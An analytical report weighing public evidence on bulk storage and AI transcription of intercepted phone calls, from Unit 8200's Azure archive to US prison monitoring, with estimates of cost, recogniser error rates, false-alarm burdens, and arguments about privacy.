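The storage figures are also imprecise. By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, which the Guardian equated to about 200 million hours of audio. That works out at 128 kilobits per second, a rate more typical of music files. Mobile calls often use about 12 kilobits per second, and at that rate the same space would hold about two billion hours. However, some of the data may not have been audio or may have belonged to other units. The Guardian later put the intercepted calls at up to 8,000 terabytes,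 in a passage reprinted in Law in Action's *Big Tech and Military*.

Microsoft's account changed during 2025. In May, after earlier press reports, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found "no evidence to date" that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. In August a spokesperson told the Guardian that the company had no information about the kind of data Unit 8200 kept in its cloud. Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the inquiry had found evidence supporting "elements" of the newspaper's reporting, including evidence that the Israeli defence ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft had disabled some of those services for a unit within the ministry.

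This admission carries weight because Microsoft had good reason to stand by its earlier answer. It is also narrower than much of the coverage suggested. SecurityWeek reported that the review had found Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance of Palestinians, but Smith did not quite say that. The investigators read Microsoft's own business records and never opened the customer's files, so they could see how much storage the ministry used but could not listen to any calls.

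Microsoft may have been blunter in private. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, cited sources who said the company told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had broken its terms of service by storing the surveillance data. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, left the public findings unchanged. The company added that it had given the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, and that it was changing how it reviews national security contracts before signing them.

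In August, the Israeli army told the Guardian that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. Microsoft's findings the next month are hard to reconcile with that denial.

Further evidence has since come from the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan accused of taking part in the Hamas-led attacks of 7 October 2023. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (October 2026), reporting on filings in the case, said that the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had collected 50 recordings of calls made that day on his two phone lines and given six to the FBI. A Shin Bet representative told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to access the originals since September 2025, because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them.

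If the account of the filing is accurate, an Israeli agency has acknowledged in writing that it kept intercepted calls on Microsoft's cloud, in this case for almost two years. The recordings may not have come from the bulk archive, since the Shin Bet could have been targeting those two lines. The filing also complicates the Guardian's report that Unit 8200 apparently moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. At least some originals apparently stayed behind or were never copied.

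There is less evidence that the unit transcribes calls. An Associated Press investigation in Fortune (2025) cited one Israeli intelligence officer who works with the systems as saying that the army uses Azure to compile material from mass surveillance, including phone calls, texts and audio messages, which it transcribes and translates. Sources in +972 Magazine's earlier investigation of the army's language models also described software that transcribed intercepted conversations. Microsoft lists language translation among the AI services it provides to the ministry, which fits these accounts, but the army could equally use it on text messages. Several anonymous people support the claim that the army transcribes some calls, but none of this evidence establishes that it transcribes all the calls it stores.

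According to the Guardian, a system called "noisy message" scans West Bank Palestinians' text messages and gives each one a risk rating, based partly on words the unit considers suspicious. The system is sometimes mentioned alongside the call archive, but it does not need speech recognition.

### Prison calls in the United States

American prisons record most inmates' calls and say so at the start of each one, so it is clear that the calls are stored. There is also good evidence that calls are transcribed. In 2021, reporters at the Thomson Reuters Foundation used public-records requests to obtain contracts and emails from several states. These showed that prisons and jails were using Verus, a LEO Technologies product that transcribed calls with Amazon's speech-to-text service and searched the text for keywords.

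LEO's newer product, Verus Voice AI, went on sale in July 2026 and identifies speakers. In the press release, as Stan reported, LEO presents the software as a way to catch inmates who use someone else's PIN, with "built-in safeguards" and qualified staff who review every finding before anyone acts on it. But on the product page, LEO offers to identify people "even when they don't want to be identified" and to match any uploaded voice sample against all conversations.

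Those descriptions cover different groups of people. Checks for PIN abuse cover inmates, but a search with any voice sample also covers the relatives and friends they call, who have no PIN. Human review does not narrow the search, because the reviewer sees only what the software has already found. Both descriptions are vendor claims and do not show how a particular jail has set up the system. The jail's contract and written search rules would show that, if the jail released them.

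Securus, a prison telephone company, trained an AI model on inmates' calls. James O'Donnell reported in MIT Technology Review in December 2025 that the company had built one version on seven years of calls from Texas prisons and was testing AI tools to detect crimes while people were still planning them. The company's president described the project on the record, so the tool's existence is not in doubt, but the claims about how well it works still come from the company itself.

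### China and Russia

Public evidence of voice identification in China is stronger than public evidence of transcription. *China: Voice Biometric Collection Threatens Privacy* (Human Rights Watch, 2017) describes a national database of voice samples, based on official tenders, police reports and company material. Police in Anhui province had collected 70,000 samples by 2015. In part of Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live, people applying for travel documents had to give a sample. The speech company iFlytek was working with the Ministry of Public Security on a pilot system to automatically pick out targeted voices in phone conversations.

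iFlytek also makes recognisers for Uyghur and Tibetan. A dictation app that understands Uyghur contains most of what police would need to transcribe a Uyghur phone call, and the United States put iFlytek on a trade blacklist in 2019, accusing it and other companies of involvement in repression in Xinjiang. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Party's AI* (2025) described state-backed work on language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, partly to monitor public opinion. These sources establish the means and the motive. They do not establish that police routinely transcribe calls in these languages, which is still an inference, though a reasonable one.

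Russian legislation passed in 2016 requires carriers to keep recordings of calls for up to six months, and the security services can obtain them. Evidence of automatic analysis comes from much weaker sources, such as *Нейросети слушают звонки, делают выводы и докладывают «наверх»* ("Neural networks listen to calls, draw conclusions and report 'upstairs'"), a short item in the Russian weekly Аргументы Недели (July 2026). It covers carriers and IT companies adopting AI that records and transcribes calls, turns them into notes, filters spam and answers on the subscriber's behalf.

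Most of that describes a service for the subscriber, similar to the scam detection on some handsets. The newspaper also suggests, without naming a source, that the monitoring might come to include people's political views and pass the conclusions to someone else. This is possible, because a carrier that transcribes calls for its customers holds text that an agency could request, but the item is not proof that the Russian state screens calls for opinions.

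### What Privacy International found about the United Kingdom

The campaign group Privacy International had to rely on leaks, procurement notices and public statements to investigate how British intelligence agencies use AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) concludes that the agencies "appear to be" using AI to gather and make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, and that the software can probably analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict movements, and identify targets.

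The firmest facts it cites are about funding, data hosting and the agencies' stated uses of AI. In July 2025 the government allocated an extra £330 million over four years to a fund that invests in technology for national security. In 2021 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had won a contract to host data for the intelligence agencies. In 2024 the then heads of the CIA and MI6 wrote that their agencies used AI for tasks including summarising and helping to "identify key information in a sea of data".

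The group does not mention the transcription of phone calls in its key findings. An agency that intercepts calls and uses AI to summarise documents could easily transcribe the calls and summarise the transcripts. It would be odd if British agencies had never tried this, but that is only an inference from the public evidence. The group attributes the gap in the evidence to secrecy and to intelligence agencies' exemptions from many rules on AI. The gap is not reassuring, because outsiders would see much the same thing if an agency transcribed every call it intercepted.

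### Voice messages

In the clearest case involving voice messages, Bloomberg reported in August 2019 that Facebook had paid hundreds of outside contractors to transcribe users' audio. Facebook confirmed this and said it had paused the work more than a week earlier. The users had turned on a Messenger option that converted voice clips to text, and the contractors were checking whether the software had interpreted the clips correctly. Facebook said the clips were anonymised, but they could still contain personal details that the speakers mentioned.

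Facebook itself admitted this, so the evidence meets the highest standard for both storage and transcription. The aim was quality control, and nobody has shown that Facebook used the transcripts to monitor people. Users who had agreed to let software transcribe their messages had not expected strangers to hear them. The same month, the news site Motherboard reported that Microsoft contractors were listening to clips of Skype calls from people who used Skype's translation feature.

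In the later case, the intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the Israeli army transcribes audio messages as well as calls. If the officer is right, the recordings must have come from unencrypted services, phones the army had seized or hacked, or backups, because end-to-end encryption protects messages on the network.

### The cases compared

The table gives the best public evidence for each case and treats storage and transcription separately. "Inference" means that the organisation has the capability and a motive, but nobody has published stronger evidence.

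| Who | Evidence that they keep audio | Evidence that they transcribe it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NSA | Leaked documents, up to 2013 | Leaked documents, up to 2013 |
| Unit 8200 | Leaked documents and 11 sources; Microsoft confirmed the storage use but not the contents | Several anonymous sources |
| US prisons and jails | Official: announced to callers | Official: contracts and emails released on request |
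| Chinese police | Official documents on voice samples; inference for calls | Inference |
| Russian carriers | Official: required by law | Press reports of subscriber services; inference for the state |
| British intelligence agencies | Official: the law provides for interception, details secret | Inference |
| Facebook, 2019 | Company admission | Company admission |

### Stated purposes and evidence of results

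Intelligence agencies usually justify monitoring as counter-terrorism. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 from 2021 to 2024, argued for it by citing a wave of attacks in 2015 by young Palestinians unknown to the security services. Targeted interception fails against such people because nobody knows whose line to tap. An officer who served under Sariel said his answer was to start "tracking everyone, all the time".

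Several sources insisted that the archive had saved Israeli lives. One officer told +972 Magazine it was reassuring that the system picked up people saying they wanted to become martyrs. But these sources had worked with the system, and they offered no case that outsiders could check. The system also failed to prevent the attacks of 7 October 2023, which killed nearly 1,200 people. Ran Heilbrunn, quoted in Lawfare, argued that the unit had come to believe that speech-to-text programs and Google could replace fluency in Arabic. This is fair criticism of how the unit worked, but 7 October is an imperfect test of the archive, which initially focused on the West Bank, not Gaza.

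The same sources described uses beyond stopping attacks. The Guardian reported that officers planning an airstrike on someone in a crowded area examined calls made by people nearby. One source said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it found one in the stored calls.

The NSA's evidence of success has a similar weakness. Articles in its internal newsletter credited voice search with helping to find smuggling tunnels in Tijuana and identify bomb threats in Mexico City. These claims may well be true, but staff wrote the articles for colleagues and had no reason to mention searches that found nothing. To judge such a tool, an outsider would need to know how many calls it scanned, how many alerts it raised, how many of those were correct and which serious cases it missed. None of the operators described here has published all of this information.

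Fighting fraud is another common justification. Chinese police and iFlytek have presented voice identification as a way to catch telephone fraudsters, and Russian carriers offer to filter unwanted calls. Filtering is easier to assess than counter-terrorism, because subscribers notice when a scam call gets through or the software blocks a genuine one. The Chinese police's claims rest on cases they chose to publicise.

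Prison companies promise that monitoring will improve safety, citing gangs, drugs, trafficking and suicide, all of which people do discuss on the phone. Securus told MIT Technology Review that its monitoring had helped disrupt trafficking and gang activity, but gave no cases that it credited specifically to the new AI tools. The Thomson Reuters Foundation obtained emails showing that staff at a jail in Calhoun County, Alabama, had also used Verus to look for calls in which inmates praised the building's cleanliness, as possible evidence against lawsuits over its conditions.

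## Estimating what mass transcription costs and how often it errs

Intelligence agencies do not publish what it costs them to monitor calls or how often their software is wrong, but the measured speed, price and accuracy of speech recognisers allow rough estimates of both. The example here is an imaginary country of 50 million people whose phone carriers hand every call to a single agency.

### The price of transcribing a country

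If each of the country's 50 million people spends 10 minutes a day on domestic calls, that makes 500 million minutes of phone use. Two people share every call, so the agency has 250 million minutes of audio to process each day, or about 4.2 million hours. The population and the 10 minutes are both assumptions, and doubling either one doubles everything that follows.

Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, measured how fast recognisers run on one Nvidia A100, a processor that data centres have used since 2020. In results updated to March 2026, Nvidia's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3, which anyone can download, transcribed about 1,000 hours of long recordings per hour. One processor running all day would therefore handle 24,000 hours, and the agency would need 174 of them. Other recognisers on the same list trade speed against accuracy:

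| Recogniser | Hours transcribed per hour | Word error rate (WER), long recordings | Processors needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parakeet CTC 0.6B | 4,383 | 13.7% | 40 |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 1,000 | 10.7% | 174 |
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 418 | 9.7% | 416 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 68.6 | 11.2% | 2,531 |

These figures assume that the processors never stand idle. People make most of their calls during the day, so the agency would have to work through the backlog at night, or buy more processors if it wanted alerts during calls. Parakeet v3 covers 25 languages. The largest version of Meta's Omnilingual recogniser covers far more, but it transcribed only 66 hours of audio per hour on short English clips. At that speed, the agency would need about 2,600 processors.

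If renting a processor costs $2 an hour (an assumption), 174 of them cost about $8,400 a day. Transcription bought as a service costs more. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed paid services at $0.37 to $22.33 per 1,000 minutes, or $92,500 to $5.6 million a day for this country. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) offers transcription at $0.10 per hour of audio until the end of the year. At that rate the agency would pay about $417,000 a day, or $3 per inhabitant per year. A supplier can cut off a customer, as Microsoft did to part of the Israeli defence ministry, so a state that plans to transcribe calls for years has good reason to run a downloaded model on its own machines.

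Storage is also cheap. At 12.2 kilobits per second, a common rate for mobile calls, a day's audio takes up about 23 terabytes if the agency merges the two speakers into one recording, and twice that if it keeps them separate. A year of merged recordings comes to about 8,350 terabytes, less than the 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data that Microsoft held in the Netherlands. At 50 kilobytes per hour of talk, a year of transcripts would fit on four 20-terabyte disks, so the agency could delete the audio after a month and keep the transcripts for decades.

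Human listening would take about 520,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day, or one for every 96 inhabitants. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and they did much besides listening to phones. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, the listeners would cost $62.5 million a day, which is 150 times Microsoft's price and more than 7,000 times the cost of the rented processors.

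The estimate leaves out the equipment that copies the calls, the engineers who run it and any translators. But even if the true cost is ten times higher, a medium-sized state could afford to transcribe everything. The quality of the transcripts might still deter it.

### Accuracy on phone calls

Speech recognisers make more errors on spontaneous speech, which makes up most phone calls and voice messages, than on people reading aloud. In 2005 the best systems had a word error rate of 20–30%, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026). The leading systems now average about 4.4% on a mixed set of recordings, with about 2% on people reading aloud and 5–12% on spontaneous speech.

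Phone calls are harder to transcribe. American researchers have long tested recognisers on Switchboard, a collection of recorded calls in which strangers discuss a set topic, and CallHome, in which people mostly ring relatives and friends. In *Beyond Fresh Starts*, Chattopadhyay, Erdmann and Ostendorf (2026) tested two live recognisers with a delay of 160 milliseconds. With the best settings, their error rates were 10.2% and 10.6% on Switchboard and 13.8% and 13.5% on CallHome. The CallHome figures are the better guide to private calls, partly because Nvidia had trained both recognisers on other Switchboard recordings. IARPA, which funded the Babel keyword-search programme, also paid for this research.

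Errors are especially common at the start of a speaker's turn, and even more so in one-word answers. On CallHome, the two recognisers got the first word of a turn wrong 28% and 35% of the time, even with the best settings. In *CARB* (2026), a test built around short replies, the word error rate on one-word answers ranged from 34% to 68%. If the caller asks "Nine at the north gate?" and her friend answers "No", the eavesdropper most needs the word that the recogniser is most likely to get wrong. Recognisers that also received the question made fewer errors overall, but they more often replaced an unexpected answer with the expected one.

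*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) also found that errors in the telecom and retail calls it analysed fell mainly on customers' names, phone numbers, order numbers and email addresses. The software sometimes failed even when customers spelled out their names. Searching transcripts for names on a watch list is therefore less reliable than the average error rate suggests.

An agency with a large archive of calls can improve on these figures by training its own recogniser on them. Godambe, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible ASR*, tested recognisers on real Indian customer-service calls sampled 8,000 times per second. Google's phone-call recogniser had a word error rate of 27.2% on Indian English and 36.9% on Hindi. The team then trained its own recogniser, first on 100,000 hours of untranscribed calls and then on 50 hours per language transcribed by people,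 plus several hundred hours transcribed by software. Its word error rate was 12.3% on Indian English and 16.6% on Hindi. Customers, who called from noisy places, were still harder to transcribe than the agents in their offices.

Those calls were all about urban transport, so a recogniser trained on them would make more errors on calls about family matters. But the method mainly needs a large stock of untranscribed calls, which bulk interception provides. In the imaginary country, people produce 100,000 hours of calls about every 35 minutes.

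A careless choice of settings can also produce far worse transcripts of the same calls. For *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) recorded 129 hours of role-played customer calls over the internet, in 14 English accents, and ran 12 downloadable recognisers on them. Whisper Large v3 had a word error rate of 15.0% when software cut the recordings at pauses and 42.9% when it cut them every 30 seconds. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B did slightly better with the 30-second cuts, with a rate of 7.8% instead of 8.3%.

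None of these error rates should reassure callers much. If we treat the word error rate as the chance that a recogniser loses a given word, and assume that errors are independent, a word said three times appears at least once in the transcript 99.7% of the time at a 14% error rate. At 46%, which is close to the best result for some dialects, it still appears about 90% of the time.

### Noise, dialects and mixed languages

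A phone network can ruin the transcripts of a recogniser that is already weak. *TeleASR-Amharic* (2026) put speech in Amharic, Ethiopia's most widely used official language, through simulated phone channels. On a 4G voice call, the best public Amharic recogniser had a word error rate of 49%, and a multilingual one from the same family had 59%. On 2G, which carries a narrower range of frequencies, the multilingual one reached 92%, and two smaller versions did worse. An eavesdropper who uses a fake base station to force a phone back to 2G therefore gets audio that is harder to transcribe.

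Arabic has the most detailed measurements. *Arab Voices* (Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 downloadable models on 14 varieties of the language. The lowest word error rate was 10.2% on Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and books, 45.6% on Palestinian speech, and 71.2% on Iraqi speech, which came mostly from phone calls. The model that did best on Palestinian speech had a character error rate of only 15.8% there, so many of its wrong words were nearly right. A reader who knows the dialect could often guess the word, but a keyword search that requires an exact match would miss it.

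Error rates for downloadable models are weak evidence of how well an army can transcribe calls after training on its own recordings, and Unit 8200 has had more Palestinian phone calls to train on than any university. Commercial systems also do better on some tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o-transcribe averaged a 34.9% error rate on North African dialects in *Almieyar* (2026), while none of Sullivan's models got below 74% on Tunisian, Algerian or Moroccan speech. *Almieyar* collected its recordings through the messaging app Telegram from people describing pictures, so its audio probably resembles voice messages more than phone calls.

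Arabic speech recognition is improving quickly. *Sada-ASR* (2026) presents a recogniser with an average error rate of 17.2% over six public Arabic test sets, compared with 40.1% for the best of three commercial services in an earlier comparison. None of the six sets consists of phone calls. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (Abdelkhalik, 2026) tests recognisers on Saudi call-centre audio. In its tests, a 2026 recogniser from Cohere had an error rate of 19.3% on one public customer-service call with a single speaker, but 37.6% on a deliberately difficult selection from real calls.

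Many people also switch languages mid-sentence, which is called code-switching. For *AfriSwitch*, Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji (2026) had people transcribe 61 hours of everyday speech that mixed English with 16 African languages and varieties. The best of five recognisers had an average error rate of 35.9%, and none got below 24% on any language. Training on African speech predicted a model's accuracy better than its size or the number of languages its makers listed as supported.

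Part of the measured gap between systems comes from spelling. If an Egyptian says the English word "meeting" and the system writes it in Arabic letters, the word counts as an error when the reference transcript uses Latin letters. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Commercial ASR Systems on Code-Switching Speech*, estimated that the word error rate overstates the differences between systems about threefold because of such mismatches. The spelling would not matter to a language model reading the transcript.

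Error rates also differ among speakers of the same language. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on emergency calls in the Caribbean, gives the average error rates as 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and notes that Koenecke's team traced the gap to how the systems handled sound, not to their language models. It also reports that Whisper Large got 89% of words wrong in Jamaican Patois, and that further training on Patois reduced a smaller version's error rate to 30%.

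Recognisers have improved for everyone since 2020, but the gap remains. In the role-played customer-service calls, Beck's 12 recognisers averaged error rates of 10.1% on African American Vernacular English and 7.1% on General American. The ratio has fallen from about 1.8 to 1.4, though the two studies used different speakers and kinds of speech. The newer study had only ten African American speakers, nine of them women, and people may speak more formally in customer-service calls than they do at home. *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Martin and Tang, 2020) examines one feature of African American grammar, the "be" in "she be working". It means that she usually works, not that she is working now, so a transcript that alters it changes what the speaker claimed.

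The largest gaps in Beck's recordings were for Scottish, Indian, Chinese and Singaporean speakers, who all had error rates of about 14–15%, twice the General American rate. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) reports that, on African-accented English, the better systems had error rates of 12–18% for Kenyan and Ugandan speakers, while many systems exceeded 25% for West and North African speakers. Most systems got more than 40% of words wrong in tests of African names, numbers and spoken financial commands.

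### Words that nobody said

Besides mishearing words, recognisers produce fluent text that matches nothing in the recording, an error researchers call hallucination. When the audio is unclear, a recogniser that relies partly on the words it has already written can continue with a likely sentence.

*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) summarises the best-known estimate, from Koenecke and colleagues in 2024: about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions contained invented content, and some 38% of those inventions were potentially harmful or misleading. The rate was higher in recordings with long pauses. Whisper can invent text from silence alone. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), it produced text in 40.3% of about 300,000 runs on sounds that contained no speech. An agency that stores each speaker's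 audio separately would need to remove the silences first, because each recording is quiet about half the time.

Estimates for phone calls are much higher, but less reliable. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) tested two LLM-based models on phone calls from CallHome and on English speeches from the European Parliament. It classed 15.8% and 20.6% of the phone utterances as invented, against 1.1% of the parliamentary ones. Its automatic rule added the word error rate to a score for the change in meaning, and counted any total above 0.7 as an invention. When people checked the rule on parliamentary speech, 98% of the flagged passages were inventions, but the rule missed more than half of all inventions. Phone utterances are often very short, so the rule probably counts some ordinary recognition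 errors as inventions. If a model gets two words out of three wrong, for example, the word error rate alone is 0.67.

Newer recognisers do much better on standard test recordings. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports invented text in about 0.01% of English samples, 0.1–0.4% of dialect samples and 0.3–1.8% of samples that mix languages. If the country's calls average two and a half minutes, people make 100 million a day, and at a rate of 0.01%, about 10,000 of them would contain words that nobody said.

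Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 20 recognisers in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* and found that a recogniser with a low word error rate can still invent dangerous text. A call of two and a half minutes contains about 375 words. If the recogniser transcribes all of them correctly but adds "bring the gun", the word error rate is only 0.8%.

An agency also cannot simply trust whatever two recognisers agree on. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people mark the words that seven recognisers invented when transcribing business calls. All seven inserted some of the same phrases, such as "okay" and "thank you". Most of these shared phrases are harmless, but even for the recognisers with the mildest inventions, a language model judged that more than a quarter severely distorted the meaning. The rates of invention ranged from 21% to 44%, but they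 don't show how often recognisers invent words in normal use, because the study chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed.

### False alarms

Suppose that 100 of the day's 100 million calls really matter, because someone in them is planning an attack. The agency's software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. Both rates are assumptions, and they are generous for software that works from phone transcripts. The share of alerts that are correct is

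$$\frac{p\,c}{p\,c + (1-p)\,w}$$

where *p* is the share of calls that matter (one in a million), *c* the share of those that the software catches and *w* the share of the rest that it wrongly flags. The agency gets 90 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so a reviewer would find one real case in every 1,100 alerts. Playing every flagged call once would take about 4,200 hours, or 520 people working all day.

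This calculation is the traditional objection to bulk monitoring: real cases are so rare that even accurate software produces far more wrong flags than correct ones. The objection depends heavily on the rate of wrong flags, so the agency would try to lower that rate with better software or a second check.

| Set-up | Real cases found | False alerts | Correct alerts | Hours to replay all alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
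| 0.1% of other calls wrongly flagged | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% | 4,170 |
| 0.001% wrongly flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% | 45 |
| 0.1%, then a language model that keeps 90% of real cases and 1% of false alerts | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% | 45 |
| The same, but the transcript misleads the language model in some cases | 81 | 5,900 | 1.4% | 250 |

With a hundredfold improvement, six reviewers could do the work and one alert in 12 would be real. Few police forces would object to leads of that quality. Using a language model to screen the alerts gives almost the same result but misses nine more cases.

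The third row assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. But if the first program flagged a call because the recogniser transcribed "bring the gun" when nobody said it, the language model receives the same false transcript. The last row assumes that 10% of the first program's false alerts come from bad transcripts and that the language model lets half of those through, which raises the final number of false alerts almost sixfold. Having the language model check the audio would help if it recognises speech more accurately than the recogniser.

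Some evidence suggests that language models are poor at checking transcripts. Barański and colleagues gave two models the correct text alongside the recogniser's version and asked which transcripts contained invented text. GPT-4o mini found 63% of those that did, but only 30% of the transcripts it flagged contained any. Gemini 2.0 Flash found 36% and was right about half of those it flagged. Both are old, small models, and current ones should do better. Agreement between models doesn't show that they are right. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* reports that, on one measure of telecom calls, human reviewers gave an average score of 0.84, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both averaged 0.48.

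Human reviewers who start from a machine transcript may tend to hear what it contains. Abdelkhalik's annotator had the audio and a machine draft, with instructions to make the draft match the speech exactly. The annotator left 63 of 72 drafts unchanged, even though the sample over-represented passages on which two recognisers disagreed.

Cheap automated review weakens the objection as far as workload is concerned, because an agency no longer has to choose between hiring many reviewers and ignoring most of its alerts. At an assumed price of one dollar per million words, a language model could read all 100 million transcripts for about $37,500 a day, without a list of topics to narrow them down first.

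An agency can count its false alerts, because reviewers see them, but it cannot easily count the important calls it missed. If 10 such calls are among 100 million that raised no alert, a random check of a million would have about a one in ten chance of finding any of them. So the agency can discard more alerts until its reviewers are satisfied, with little idea of what it has missed.

False alerts would also affect many people, since each one concerns two speakers. At 100,000 false alerts a day, the average inhabitant would take part in a wrongly flagged call about 1.5 times a year. At 1,000 a day, about one person in 70 would be in such a call each year. The alerts would probably be unevenly distributed, since recognisers' error rates are twice as high for some groups as for others, but this is an inference because the accuracy studies did not measure alerts.

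The objection also applies only to rare events. If the agency looked for something that comes up in 1% of calls, such as anger at the government, the same software would produce 900,000 correct alerts a day and 99,000 false ones. Nine out of ten alerts would be right.

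## Judging the harm to privacy and civil liberties

Software that searches calls for anger at the government might be right nine times out of ten, and it could do more damage to political life than a clumsy system that flagged people almost at random. Accuracy therefore cannot settle whether a monitoring system is acceptable. Anyone who has to judge one, such as a regulator, a works council or a prisoner's lawyer, can start with these questions:

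| Question | Easier to justify | Harder to justify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose speech is it? | One named suspect's | A whole population's |
| Who collects it? | A body that a court or the speakers can hold to account | A body that the speakers cannot sue, vote out or avoid |
| How long do they keep it? | Days, and outsiders can check the deletion | Years, or no stated period |
| What do they search for? | A short list, written down beforehand | Whatever an official thinks of asking that day |
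| What can happen to the speaker? | Nothing until a person has replayed the audio | An automatic score leads straight to a dismissal or an arrest |
| How can the speaker object? | She learns of the monitoring and can correct the transcript | She never finds out |

Similar technology can do very different amounts of harm. Co-op Legal Services grades its staff's calls against a fixed list of criteria, and the likely consequence is an awkward talk with a manager. The main remaining question is how long the firm keeps its customers' words. The Israeli army's archive does badly on almost every measure. It covers a population most of whom cannot vote for the government in charge, and one source described officers searching it for a reason to arrest someone they had already picked. It does best on retention, with a typical period of about a month.

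If an operator refuses to answer one of these questions, it is safest to assume the worse answer, because the operator can find out whether anyone played a call and the caller cannot.

An official may accept that a surveillance system does harm but argue that the harm is worth it. E-International Relations lists principles for judging that argument, adapted from just war theory: just cause, right intention, correct authority, declaration, chance of success, necessity, proportionality, and discrimination between targets and bystanders. What counts as a just cause depends on who is watching. For example, a well-founded suspicion of an affair may give someone's partner a reason to monitor them, but it does not give the state one.

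### The argument that a machine cannot invade privacy

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, made the best-known defence of automatic monitoring in the Washington Post in December 2005, days after the New York Times revealed that the NSA had been eavesdropping without warrants on some Americans' international calls. TeachPrivacy, the blog of the law professor Daniel Solove, quotes the central claim, that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". Written out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

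1. People lose privacy only when another mind learns something private about them. (Posner leaves this premise unstated.)
2. A computer is not a sentient being, so it learns nothing in that sense.
3. There is far too much data for people to read, so computers sift it before any officer sees it.
4. The sifting therefore invades nobody's privacy. It even protects most people, because officers never see what the software discards.
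5. Privacy is at stake only when the software picks out a conversation and an officer wants to read it.

In another text, quoted by the columnist Cathy Young (2006), Posner wrote that an officer who wanted to scrutinise a flagged conversation would be limited by FISA, the American law on intelligence wiretaps. The argument is therefore reassuring only as far as those limits hold, and Posner complained that the law made such intelligence work difficult. *Posner forgets himself* (Healy, 2005) replied that the accurate word was "illegal", and attributed the NSA's move from foreign to domestic spying to officials' usual tendency to watch everyone because they can. Nine years later, The Intercept (2014) reported, Posner told a conference that the NSA should have "carte blanche" to collect what it wants, since privacy deserves very little weight against national security. That view would leave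 little to restrain an officer who wants to read a flagged call.

### Does privacy depend on access or on control?

Philosophers disagree about whether privacy is lost only when someone learns something. Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, holds that it is, a view called the access account. He imagines leaving his diary in a café and returning half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. If she has not opened it, he argues, he has lost control of the diary but none of his privacy.

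Macnish accepts that collecting calls can cause harm even if nobody reads them. In another version of the story, the stranger has still not opened the diary, but she pretends that she has and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. The owner keeps his privacy but suffers the same fear as if she had read it. Taking the diary also changes who controls the risk. The owner used to decide whether to reveal its contents, and he gained or suffered from his own choice. Now the stranger decides and may profit, while he bears the harm. If he can't tell whether she has read the diary, it is sensible for him to act as if she has.

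Macnish considers the objection that a diary left in a café is an odd model for an agency that deliberately collects calls. He imagines a spy who aims a laser microphone at a couple's window, but the couple suspect it and play music against the glass to block it. He says the spy has done wrong by trying but has not violated the privacy of the conversation. He thinks campaigners who accuse the NSA of a mass invasion of privacy make it easy for the agency to reply that its analysts read very little, and that they would do better to base their case on the loss of security.

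In *Too Much Info*, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2020) defend the control account of privacy with an example. Smith secretly taps the phone of his neighbour Jones, but Jones is on holiday for months and never uses it. Smith hears nothing, yet it seems clear that he has violated Jones's right to privacy. They conclude that a violation occurs when someone is responsible for an act that takes away another person's ability to keep others from getting their personal information. They call this ability negative control. A person loses it only if somebody attempts to get the information, so a neighbour who invents a device for seeing through walls but never points it at anyone has not violated anyone's privacy.

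Mainz and Uhrenfeldt hold that, on this definition, the NSA violates people's right to privacy by storing their data, even if no employee ever looks at it. One could object that an agency that copies every call has tried to get the recordings but hasn't yet tried to learn what any particular caller said. But the tap on Jones's phone seems the closer comparison, because the agency has already pointed its device at her.

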